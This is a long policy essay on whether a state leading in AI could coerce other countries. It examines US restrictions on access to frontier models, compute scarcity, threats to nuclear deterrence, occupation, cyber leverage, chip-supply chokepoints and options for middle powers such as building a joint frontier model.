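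By early May GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). OpenAI also limited access to its specialised cyber model. Competition between American companies can give foreign customers an alternative supplier only if no single government controls access to all of the companies' best models.

The American government has moved some way towards that. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July both companies needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026) describes a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that would decide which partners could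 use new models.

In August the government briefed companies on a framework under which they could voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. According to Fortune (2026), the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing said the government had not clearly defined either condition. The framework does not cover open-weight models, and smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

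Britain then seemed to lose the early access to new models that it had built up over several years. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations received it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that AISI had never before missed a major model in this way. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

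Anthropic did not explain its decision, but it was probably responding to a request from the Trump administration. The Telegraph reported in October that the administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and had since dropped the request. The Reuters summary, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), mentions no British concession in return. The request cannot have stopped all sharing, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, around the time of the dispute over Mythos 5.1.

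The policy also had a drawback for the United States. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI. If so, keeping models from AISI left fewer skilled people looking for dangers in American AI.

### A cutoff without a demand

The United States showed with its June directive that it can deny AI to other countries. A single letter to one company cut off every foreign user from that company's best models within hours, and no ally could reverse it.

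The United States did not ask other countries for anything in the Fable case, so the case does not prove that it can make them obey. Britain could not have recovered Fable by lowering a tariff or dropping a law, so we cannot tell from this case how much it would have given up. Sechser's dataset of military threats excludes cases without an explicit demand, and a similar dataset of technological threats would have to exclude this one.

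The order put pressure on Anthropic. If Sacks's account is right, the government demanded that the company fix or withdraw Fable, punished it for refusing, and restored access after it made promises. That looks like successful compellence, but the target was an American company subject to American law.

The episode may make a future threat against a state more believable, but it also makes it harder to believe an assurance that complying will preserve access. Suppose a state values access to the leader's best AI at 10, and sees a 60 percent chance of losing it if it refuses a demand and a 10 percent chance if it complies. Complying reduces its expected loss from 6 to 1, so it will give up anything worth less than 5. If Lutnick's power to reimpose restrictions leads the state to put the chance of losing access after complying at 40 percent, it will give up only things worth less than 2.

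Other governments may have made concessions without waiting for a demand. In late June, with the restrictions still in place or just ending, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI. There is no evidence that the restrictions caused the EU to join. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman saying that EU legislation was not up for negotiation, which suggests that the restrictions did not soften the EU's position on its own laws.

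The ban also harmed Americans. They lost Fable and Mythos too, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter saying that this hampered efforts to find and repair flaws. The order also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have helped fix the reported jailbreak. Truman's threat to the French army in 1945 did Americans almost no such harm.

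A better-prepared leader could avoid much of this harm. Blocking one country's companies is easier than checking every user's nationality, and AI companies already refuse customers in China. With good identity checks, the United States could cut off Britain alone and leave its own citizens' access intact.

A leader that withheld AI would still lose customers who feared being cut off next. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the embargo damaged the administration's aim of getting the world to build on American AI. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the embargo was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States weaponizes AI against its allies. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments would work with American technology where they could and otherwise build without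 it. Britain already had a £500 million fund for its own AI developers, and the embargo gave it another reason to spend the money.

These efforts may do little to restrain Washington soon. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. The ban was also a much milder test of dependence than losing every American model for a year would have been. Users could still turn to GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, and the full ban lasted two weeks.

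### Why access could become scarce

In *Cut Off*, written before the June order, Leicht argues that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective. Many middle powers plan to concentrate on using other countries' models well rather than build their own. This plan works only if somebody keeps selling them the best models, and Leicht gives three reasons why those sales may stop.

The first reason to restrict access to AI is security. Developers that fear misuse will give a dangerous model to trusted defenders before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They also want to stop distillation, in which rivals train their own models on a model's outputs. A company that spends billions on a model can't easily recover the money if rivals can imitate it within six months, so it will check customers more strictly and may exclude some countries.

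Compute is also scarce. A company can sell another copy of ordinary software at almost no cost, so it has a strong reason to serve every country, but each additional user of an AI model takes up chips that could serve someone else. Leicht accepts that today's abilities will get much cheaper, but argues that the newest abilities have become more expensive and that countries competing with each other need them.

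A shortage of chips makes withholding AI cheaper for the leader. Suppose its companies can serve 100 customers and 150 want access. If they cut off a country with ten customers, they can sell to ten waiting customers elsewhere and lose no revenue. If only 90 customers want access, cutting off the same ten costs them a ninth of their sales. A threat to cut off access is therefore more believable when AI is scarce. Countries with large markets also lose some of the bargaining power they usually have as buyers.

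Leicht's last reason is that the American government could adopt controls on AI out of genuine security concerns, then use its power over access for other purposes. Leicht observes that the Trump administration often links unrelated issues, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. It could use access to AI in the same way.

Leicht forecasts that, if these trends continue, American security agencies would see a new model first, followed by trusted defenders, most of them American, and then companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get limited versions months later. The events of June and July partly support this forecast. American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone else, and the government gained a say over who got it next. But Fable, the version for general use, was back on sale worldwide within three weeks, and the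 restrictions so far have mostly concerned cybersecurity.

Leicht suggests ways to avoid this future. Countries could offer American companies cheap power for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. A company that broke its contract would lose the electricity for an expensive data centre, so it would have reason to lobby Washington against cutting off access. Better security would also help, because developers would have less to fear from releasing a model or running it abroad.

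### When an older model is good enough

The main reply to Leicht is that most users don't need the best model. Open-weight models are only some months behind, and nobody can take a model back once users have downloaded it. The cybersecurity leaders who opposed the ban argued that Anthropic's models were only slightly better than rivals such as Kimi 2.7, which is free to download. Leicht told Axios that open Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses.

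This is probably right about most everyday work. A model that could translate contracts, answer customers, summarise medical notes, tutor or write routine software well in March will still do so in September. If each year's models make a company 4 percent more productive, staying six months behind leaves it about 2 percent less productive than it would otherwise be, and a government would not give up much to avoid that loss.

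A short delay matters much more when an opponent has the better model. Suppose Mythos can find 100 serious flaws in a bank's software and an open-weight model can find 70 of them. A bank with only the open-weight model could repair those 70 and might then be safe from criminals using the same model, but a state with Mythos could exploit the other 30. Leicht notes that the leader's intelligence agencies might want to use newly found flaws before anyone repairs them.

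Other countries get some protection even without access. When an American company uses Mythos to repair a web browser, people everywhere receive the update. But nobody in the United States has much reason to check the software of the Portuguese tax office or a Kenyan power company. States therefore need access most for software they built or adapted themselves.

Some military uses are also urgent. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that drones, counter-drone systems and cyber defence now use the most capable models. An older model may guide a drone well enough against last year's defences but fail against defences that a newer model helped design. An older model also speeds up AI research less than a newer one does.

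A threat to withhold access to a cyber model would be strongest just after the model's release and weaken as open-weight models caught up, which recently took six to seven months. A state facing a demand to change a law permanently could decide to endure those months of danger. But the leader could repeat the threat with its next model, so the state might be choosing between the new law and being exposed to attack for much of every year. The state could reduce the danger by taking important systems offline or paying people to inspect them, at least until AI found flaws too subtle for people to see.

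## Whether an AI lead could defeat armed resistance and nuclear deterrence

A state that has lost its export markets and its access to the best AI can still refuse the leader's most extreme demands if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to destroy the leader's cities. This second-strike capability doesn't require a large economy. North Korea is very poor, but its nuclear weapons make its government fairly safe from invasion.

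Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If the leader is one of them, it must be able to disarm the other eight or stop their weapons from reaching their targets for the strong version of the claim to be true. An article that Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI both published describes how a leader with this ability could "demand tribute from other nations on pain of annihilation", but leaves open whether AI would make this possible.

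### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines in a vast and noisy ocean. Sam Winter-Levy and former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that submarines sometimes collide because they can't hear each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find and sink every submarine at about the same time.

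AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes satellites that would use radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines and lasers to spot stationary ones within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

The other side could jam these sensors, play recordings of submarines to draw the drones away, or keep its submarines in home waters it can guard. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar improves detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new undersea technology to protect these submarines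 more than it endangers them.

An expert cited by Asia Times, however, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, making submarines detectable. The United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War, so concealment has failed before. Sanchez's finding is strong evidence about sensors that engineers already understand, but it can't rule out a new sensor that a superintelligence might invent.

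China and Russia also put missiles on large trucks. AI could search satellite images for these launchers much faster than human analysts. The countermeasures are often simple, such as nets over roads, dummy trucks, tunnels, and short drives at unpredictable times. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites.

The war between the United States and Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, gives some idea of how well strikes can destroy missile launchers. About five weeks later, American intelligence thought half of Iran's launchers were intact, including some that the strikes had buried, according to *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (Kogan, 2026). *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by May, an estimated 70 percent or so of mobile launchers remained. CNN's sources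 said the launchers were hard to track because Iran moved them after firing (KQ2).

Iran was far behind the United States in AI but still hid most of its launchers through weeks of bombing. The comparison is limited because the United States used conventional weapons. A nuclear attacker that could destroy everything for kilometres around would not need a launcher's exact location.

### Silos, missile defence and command systems

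Missiles in underground silos don't move, so they depend on thick concrete or on launching before the attack arrives. Concrete now protects them much less than it once did. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Lieber and Press, Belfer Center, 2017) estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 90 percent chance three decades later. A government can still fire its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, but it may have less than half an hour to decide, or only ten minutes if the attacking submarine is nearby.

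The leader could also try to shoot down any missiles that survived. Long-range missiles travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and each can release decoys that look like warheads to radar. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and guide the interceptors. The trailing state could respond with more decoys, or with hypersonic missiles that change course. It could also bypass missile defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that travels long distances by itself, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities in advance.

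The leader in AI could stop the order to use nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons themselves. An AI that was very good at cyberattacks might blind early-warning systems or block messages to missile crews. The usual defence is an air gap, which physically disconnects a system from outside networks. Governments also use several separate communication systems and bunkers as deep as 700 metres. Some countries have arranged to retaliate even if all of these fail. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

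A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. A delay could still give the leader time to find more submarines and trucks.

### How many surviving warheads are enough

Suppose a trailing state has 100 warheads, and the leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, five would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. To have even a 50 percent chance of destroying all 100, the leader would need a 99.3 percent chance of destroying each one.

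The outcomes for individual warheads would probably not be independent. If five submarines carry 20 warheads each, the leader destroys 20 warheads with each submarine it sinks. A single sensor network might also find all the warheads, or one trick might work against it everywhere. The average number of surviving warheads stays at five, but the chance of destroying them all changes greatly.

| What succeeds or fails together | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Average survivors if any do |
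|---|---|---|---|
| Each warhead separately | 5 | 0.6% | 5 |
| Each of five submarines with 20 warheads | 5 | 77% | 22 |
| The whole attack | 5 | 95% | 100 |

If a state's nuclear weapons tend to survive or be destroyed together, a perfect attack is much more likely, but the retaliation after an imperfect one is also much more destructive. A trailing state therefore has good reason to keep submarines, trucks and silos, since one breakthrough is unlikely to defeat all three.

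Missile defence could also change the result. If the leader could shoot down 90 percent of the surviving warheads and the outcomes were independent, it would have about a 39 percent chance of losing at least one city.

Experts disagree about whether that would deter it. Most academic theorists of deterrence think a few surviving warheads are enough, because no political gain is worth several cities. American governments have long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what is at issue. If *π* is the chance that a first strike succeeds completely and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, the strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

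(1 − *π*) × *D* / *π*

when the cost of the strike itself is small. If *π* is 0.6 percent, the prize has to be worth about 170 times the damage. At 61 percent, it has to be worth about two thirds of the damage, and at 95 percent only about a twentieth. A government that wanted to rule the world might accept the last of these odds, though it would be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of losing a hundred cities.

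### Fearon's case and the best reply to it

No leader could know that a disarming strike had a 95 percent chance of success. James Fearon bases much of his argument on this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The strike would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly the first time, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. An AI could run simulations, but these would depend on guesses about forces that the other side was trying to hide.

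Fearon also argues that there are some facts no intelligence could discover. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence can't know the result before the order goes out. A defender can easily add this kind of randomness, for example by rolling dice to decide how its trucks move. Edward Geist of RAND thinks that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally impossible, and that AI will be at least as useful for deception as for detection. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, cites Geist's suggestion that AI could become a "fog of war machine".

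A state with nuclear weapons can stay secure without having AI as good as the leader's. Fearon says such weapons change a conflict from a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, into an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un, for example, presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. The one exception Fearon makes is if AI could control the minds of generals or presidents.

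The best reply comes from Pimpale, who argues that disarming a nuclear state has always been physically possible but far too expensive. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the trailing state can always afford to add missiles. If AI did most of the leader's engineering, testing and paperwork, an interceptor might cost only $100,000, and the leader could afford to keep adding interceptors.

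This example works only if costs fall a hundredfold. Pimpale actually forecasts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even that may be too optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper components. Pimpale expects these because much of a component's price covers engineering. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

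A leader whose economy had outgrown all others might not need a cheaper way to counter a rival's military spending. If its economy were 100 times the size of the rival's, it could spend $10 to counter every $1 the rival spent, and the share of its economy it spent would be only a tenth of the rival's.

Time is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, because the countermeasures work only if the trailing state takes them before the attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, a trailing state that relied on such programmes could not keep up.

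The leader would also need time to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors and build underwater drones, and its rivals would see many of these. Winter-Levy is more worried about improvements they can't see, such as software that suddenly finds every mobile launcher in images that the leader already collects. A frightened state can take some precautions within days, such as sending more submarines to sea or dispersing its mobile launchers. It could also let junior officers launch missiles, or prepare to fire at the first sign of attack, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. These measures would preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

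Fearon's case is therefore strongest for Russia and China, which have hundreds or thousands of warheads and several ways to deliver them, and weaker for small nuclear states. If an attacker has the same independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 warheads, it has a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. Lieber and Press likewise expect better sensors and accuracy to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states.

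### Demands too small for a nuclear threat

Nuclear weapons help much less against ordinary demands. Suppose the leader demands a lower tariff and the target threatens to destroy one of the leader's cities in return. The leader would not believe the threat, because its retaliation would hurt the target far more than lowering the tariff would. China had hundreds of nuclear warheads during the tariff dispute of 2025, but it responded with tariffs and export controls on rare earths.

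A leader could try to exploit this by dividing a large demand into many small ones, which Schelling called salami tactics. It might ask for a tariff cut, then access to a port, then a say in choosing ministers, with no single demand enough to justify a war. The target can announce in advance which demand it will treat as a threat to its survival. Both sides may then misjudge where that line is, and this risk helps make the leader cautious.

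The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can protect a state from conquest, but not from bad terms of trade. It is therefore a strong objection to the claim that the winner of an AI race could conquer other states, but hardly an objection to the weaker claim that the winner could impose bad terms of trade on them.

### How quickly others can adopt new weapons

Most states have no nuclear weapons and would have to resist with conventional forces unless an ally would use its nuclear weapons for them. How well they could resist depends partly on how quickly new weapons spread. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Few navies have mastered aircraft carriers, for example, because they are very expensive and very hard to operate. Expensive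 innovations tend to help rich states stay dominant, but a cheap one that requires a lot of reorganisation can help newcomers, because established forces are reluctant to change.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which made all earlier battleships obsolete, and Germany had comparable ships within three years. But China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service more than a decade after the American F-22 and at first used Russian engines, even though Chinese hackers had stolen American designs. As in chip-making, much of the necessary knowledge comes from experience and isn't written down.

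These theories suggest that trailing states would struggle to copy an AI-designed stealth bomber or missile shield. But AI might weaken the barrier that the Gillis describe. A trailing state would depend less on decades of experience if it had AI that could work out why an engine blade kept cracking. Its AI would only need to be good enough to solve problems that the leader had already solved.

### Drones in Ukraine

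Cheap drones spread much faster than stealth fighters. In a 2016 article on drone warfare, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that effective drones also needed satellites, communications and trained staff that most countries lacked. That fairly described large American drones, but Ukraine has since built an enormous force of small ones.

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and drones now cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. Drone makers talk directly to soldiers and change their designs within weeks. Much of this information comes from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to exaggerate, but conditions at the front support the general picture. Despite its far larger army and economy, Russia can hardly advance through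 a strip about 20 miles wide where drones quickly find anyone who moves.

Fearon expects AI to help defenders on land for the same reason. An attacker has to cross open ground, so better sensors and more accurate weapons expose it more than they expose dug-in troops. This is only a tendency, since Azerbaijan used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

Ferguson disagrees that drones favour small countries, because he expects AI to coordinate huge drone forces from large data centres, which would favour whichever country had the most factories and computers. He thinks Ukraine is succeeding because Russia is incompetent and has worse AI. If so, Ukraine's success shows that a smaller country can resist a larger one, but not that it could resist a country with much better AI.

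### Iran and the United States

Iran was at war with the United States, the leader in AI. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many commanders. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but in early December they were still exchanging strikes and their talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iran's ports. Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and was still claiming attacks on ships there.

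Iran also kept much of its arsenal. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* cites a November American estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock, and reports that it could build about 50 more each month. Officials said Iran's recovery had affected President Trump's thinking about whether to strike again. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the survival of Iran's forces partly to five decades of tunnelling, which made it nearly impossible to tell from above what the bombs had destroyed.

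Even with overwhelming firepower and the best AI in the world, the United States had not made Iran accept its terms after nine months. But it did enormous damage, and few governments would choose to resist if they expected the same.

Ferguson thinks the United States failed because it had neglected drones. He argues that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have found many more of Iran's launchers and speedboats, and might have kept the strait open. The American armed forces had far fewer. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to increase production to 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make about ten million in 2026. This fits Horowitz's theory, since the obstacle was an established organisation that was slow to change. A country with better AI would still have to build the factories and persuade its generals to use the drones.

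### Defeating an army and governing a country

A leader that did all this could probably destroy the army of almost any non-nuclear state. If it then wanted the people of that country to obey its laws, pay taxes or work in its factories, it would have to govern them.

Controlling an occupied country against armed resistance has usually taken very many soldiers. The RAND analyst James Quinlivan found that occupiers facing serious unrest have often needed about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 90 million people, roughly the size of Iran, that is 1.8 million soldiers or police, about four times the number of full-time soldiers in the US Army. The occupier also has to keep its forces there for years while some of them die, and voters at home usually lose patience before the local resistance gives up.

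Robots could remove much of that problem. If a robot could do a soldier's work for $30,000 a year, 1.8 million robots would cost $54 billion a year, well under a tenth of what the United States spends on its armed forces. Voters also wouldn't lose sons or daughters, since robots would take the soldiers' place. Nobody has built such a robot yet, and patrolling a hostile city is much harder than working in a warehouse.

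Surveillance could also let an occupier tell insurgents from everyone else. Occupiers have relied on local informers, who often lie or are too frightened to talk. AI could follow every phone, face and car in a city, and listen to conversations in any language. The closest existing example is Xinjiang, in western China, where the government has used cameras, checkpoints, phone inspections and mass detention to control the Uyghur population since about 2017. Organised violence there has almost disappeared. But China already governed the region and hired tens of thousands of extra police. A foreign occupier would have to install its cameras under fire, and resistance groups could use cheap drones to attack power lines and robot charging stations.

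Even complete surveillance would work better for preventing revolt than for getting skilled work out of people. A guard can check whether a miner has filled a cart, but would struggle to tell whether a chip engineer was trying to fix a fault. An AI that could judge the engineer's work might also be able to do it, which would give the leader less reason to occupy the country.

### Cyberattacks instead of invasion

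A state with an AI lead might avoid occupying a country by threatening to shut down its power stations, banks and hospitals until its government gave in. The target would have more reason to believe this threat than a nuclear one, because carrying it out would risk few of the leading state's own lives.

Cyberattacks, sanctions and information campaigns have so far had "extremely mixed" results against nuclear-armed states, according to Winter-Levy. Cyberattacks have not worked much better against states without nuclear weapons. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually.

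One difficulty with threatening a cyberattack is that if the attacker says which flaw it will use, the target can repair it. If the attacker says nothing specific, the target may not believe the threat. An AI leader that knew of hundreds of flaws could avoid this problem by using one to black out a city for an hour and keeping the rest in reserve. The target would then know that the threat was real but not which other flaws to repair.

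The target can also weaken the threat by limiting the damage. Suppose the attacks would do damage worth 50 and the target thinks there is a 60 percent chance they would happen if it refused. Its expected loss from refusing would be 30, so it would give up a tariff worth 20. If it could cut the damage to 25 by disconnecting important equipment and going back to manual controls, as the Ukrainian engineers did, its expected loss would fall to 15 and it would keep the tariff. A country whose factories and hospitals relied on AI for most of their work would find it much harder to disconnect.

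Fearon adds that cyberattacks make every military plan less reliable, because a commander can't rule out that an enemy has already broken into the system. If both sides fear this, each has more reason to avoid war. A leader that could clear its own networks while paralysing its opponent's would have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least for a short time. Against a nuclear state, it would also have to be sure that an attack on the power grid didn't look like an attempt to disable the missiles.

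## What trailing states can use as counter-leverage

The claim's fifth premise is that trailing states have no effective counter-leverage. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, but few states have them and they are of little use against small demands. Other options range from withholding chip-making machines to building limits into the leader's own AI. The value of each depends on which states could use it, what they would lose by using it, and whether it would still work once the leader was further ahead.

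### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The United States designs most AI chips but can't make the best ones without its allies. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* estimates that Nvidia has about 88 percent of the world market for AI processors. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML makes.

| Supply | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Main limit on using it |
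|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | American parts and licences |
| Most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Over 90% | Taiwan needs American help against China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% | American troops defend South Korea; the American company Micron makes most of the rest |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for chips | Several Japanese companies | 90% | American troops defend Japan |

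If these supplies were cut off, the leader could still run the data centres it already had. If its compute would otherwise have doubled over the next year, a complete cutoff would leave it with half the compute it expected. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, its research would then be about 29 percent slower than without the cutoff. Stopping shipments of chips or memory would have an effect within months. Withholding new lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because chip factories could keep using the machines they had, though without help from ASML's engineers.

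The best test of this kind of leverage so far was discouraging for middle powers. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China an older but still advanced type of lithography machine. The Dutch agreed, although China accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2023. The Dutch government let ASML keep shipping some machines for a few months, then revoked the licences after the Americans complained.

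The American government could have forced a decision much earlier with a rule that lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called this rule a "pistol on the table". The American officials said they had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

The Dutch could not have retaliated without enormous harm to themselves. The light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from San Diego, and ASML makes these machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only if the leader can't easily replace the supply and would suffer more than the middle power from losing it. The middle power must also be able to withstand retaliation in other areas, such as finance and security.

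The Dutch government was defending only part of one company's sales, so it had little reason to take such risks. A government that feared for its independence might accept them. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* calls withholding ASML's machines an "appealing desperation move".

Japan has used its chip materials against another American ally. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had used as forced labour before 1945, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korea needed for chips and screens. South Korean companies found other suppliers and kept their factories running. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to pay the compensation from a Korean fund. The controls may have contributed to that offer, but the offer came almost four years after they began.

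*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that chokepoints would be useful in almost any future, and most valuable if AI advanced quickly and the best models were far better than the cheap alternatives. But a leader with AI that good would also have the best chance of designing replacements for foreign machines and materials. It would still have to build the factories, so chokepoints could continue to provide leverage for a while after superintelligence arrived. Taiwan's leverage is already set to shrink because TSMC is building factories in Arizona.

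### Turning to the rival leader

Tom Davidson's 2026 plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, relies on the United States needing allies to stay ahead of China. In the plan's first stage, middle powers support the United States with chips, diplomacy and military help, and demand access to frontier AI in return. If the United States refuses, they threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Davidson admits this is far outside what governments would consider today.

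An ally has more leverage when it threatens to switch sides than when it threatens to stop helping. Suppose the leader has a strength of 50, its rival has 40, and the ally adds 5 to whichever side it supports. With the ally's help, the leader is ahead by 15. If the ally becomes neutral, the lead falls to 10, and if it joins the rival, the lead falls to 5.

This leverage depends on a close race. If the leader's own strength were 500, losing the ally to the rival would reduce its lead only from 465 to 455. The ally would also lose its leverage if the rival gave up, offered equally bad terms, or agreed with the leader not to compete for allies.

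During the Cold War, countries gained from being able to choose between two superpowers, but they also took risks. In 1956 the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union then financed the dam. Cuba relied on Soviet support for three decades, and its economy shrank by about a third when that support ended.

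The countries with the most valuable chokepoints would find it hardest to turn to China. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan want American protection partly because of China. The Netherlands relies on the United States for protection against Russia, which has close ties to China. Countries that can deal with both sides more freely usually have less to offer. Kazakhstan, for example, has attracted both American and Chinese investment, but an expert quoted in Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) says it is in a "very precarious spot".

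A country could instead commit to one leading state and negotiate good terms at the start. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and got access to advanced models. But it will have few other options if American priorities change.

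### Building a frontier model together

Middle powers could also try to build their own frontier model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that this would cost a group of democracies about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
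| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Supercomputers and rented compute for the first months | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

The project would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly as many as one major American AI company already plans to add. Leicht warns that the figures are educated guesses.

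Money is probably not the biggest obstacle. Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, and $125 billion a year would be about half a percent of their combined output. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American output.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also argues that countries outside the United States and China should pool their resources. According to a Paris Peace Forum summary, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. That figure overstates the talent available to these countries because it includes people who have moved to American companies.

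The project would have to buy its chips from the United States, the country it was trying to become independent of. Leicht suggests a "coercion shield": if the United States blocked the sale of chips, the coalition would withhold lithography machines and, if South Korea had joined, memory. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. The coalition would be asking for very little, and American officials might not expect the project to succeed. But the coalition would be using its best leverage to protect the project, so it could not also use it to bargain for access to American models.

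Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes bargaining for that access first. The coalition would combine its members' chokepoints with other assets, such as Canadian and Norwegian energy, and start building its own model only if the bargaining failed. This order seems better because the United States could break up either coalition by making separate deals with its members, and it would be much cheaper to find that out before spending $500 billion.

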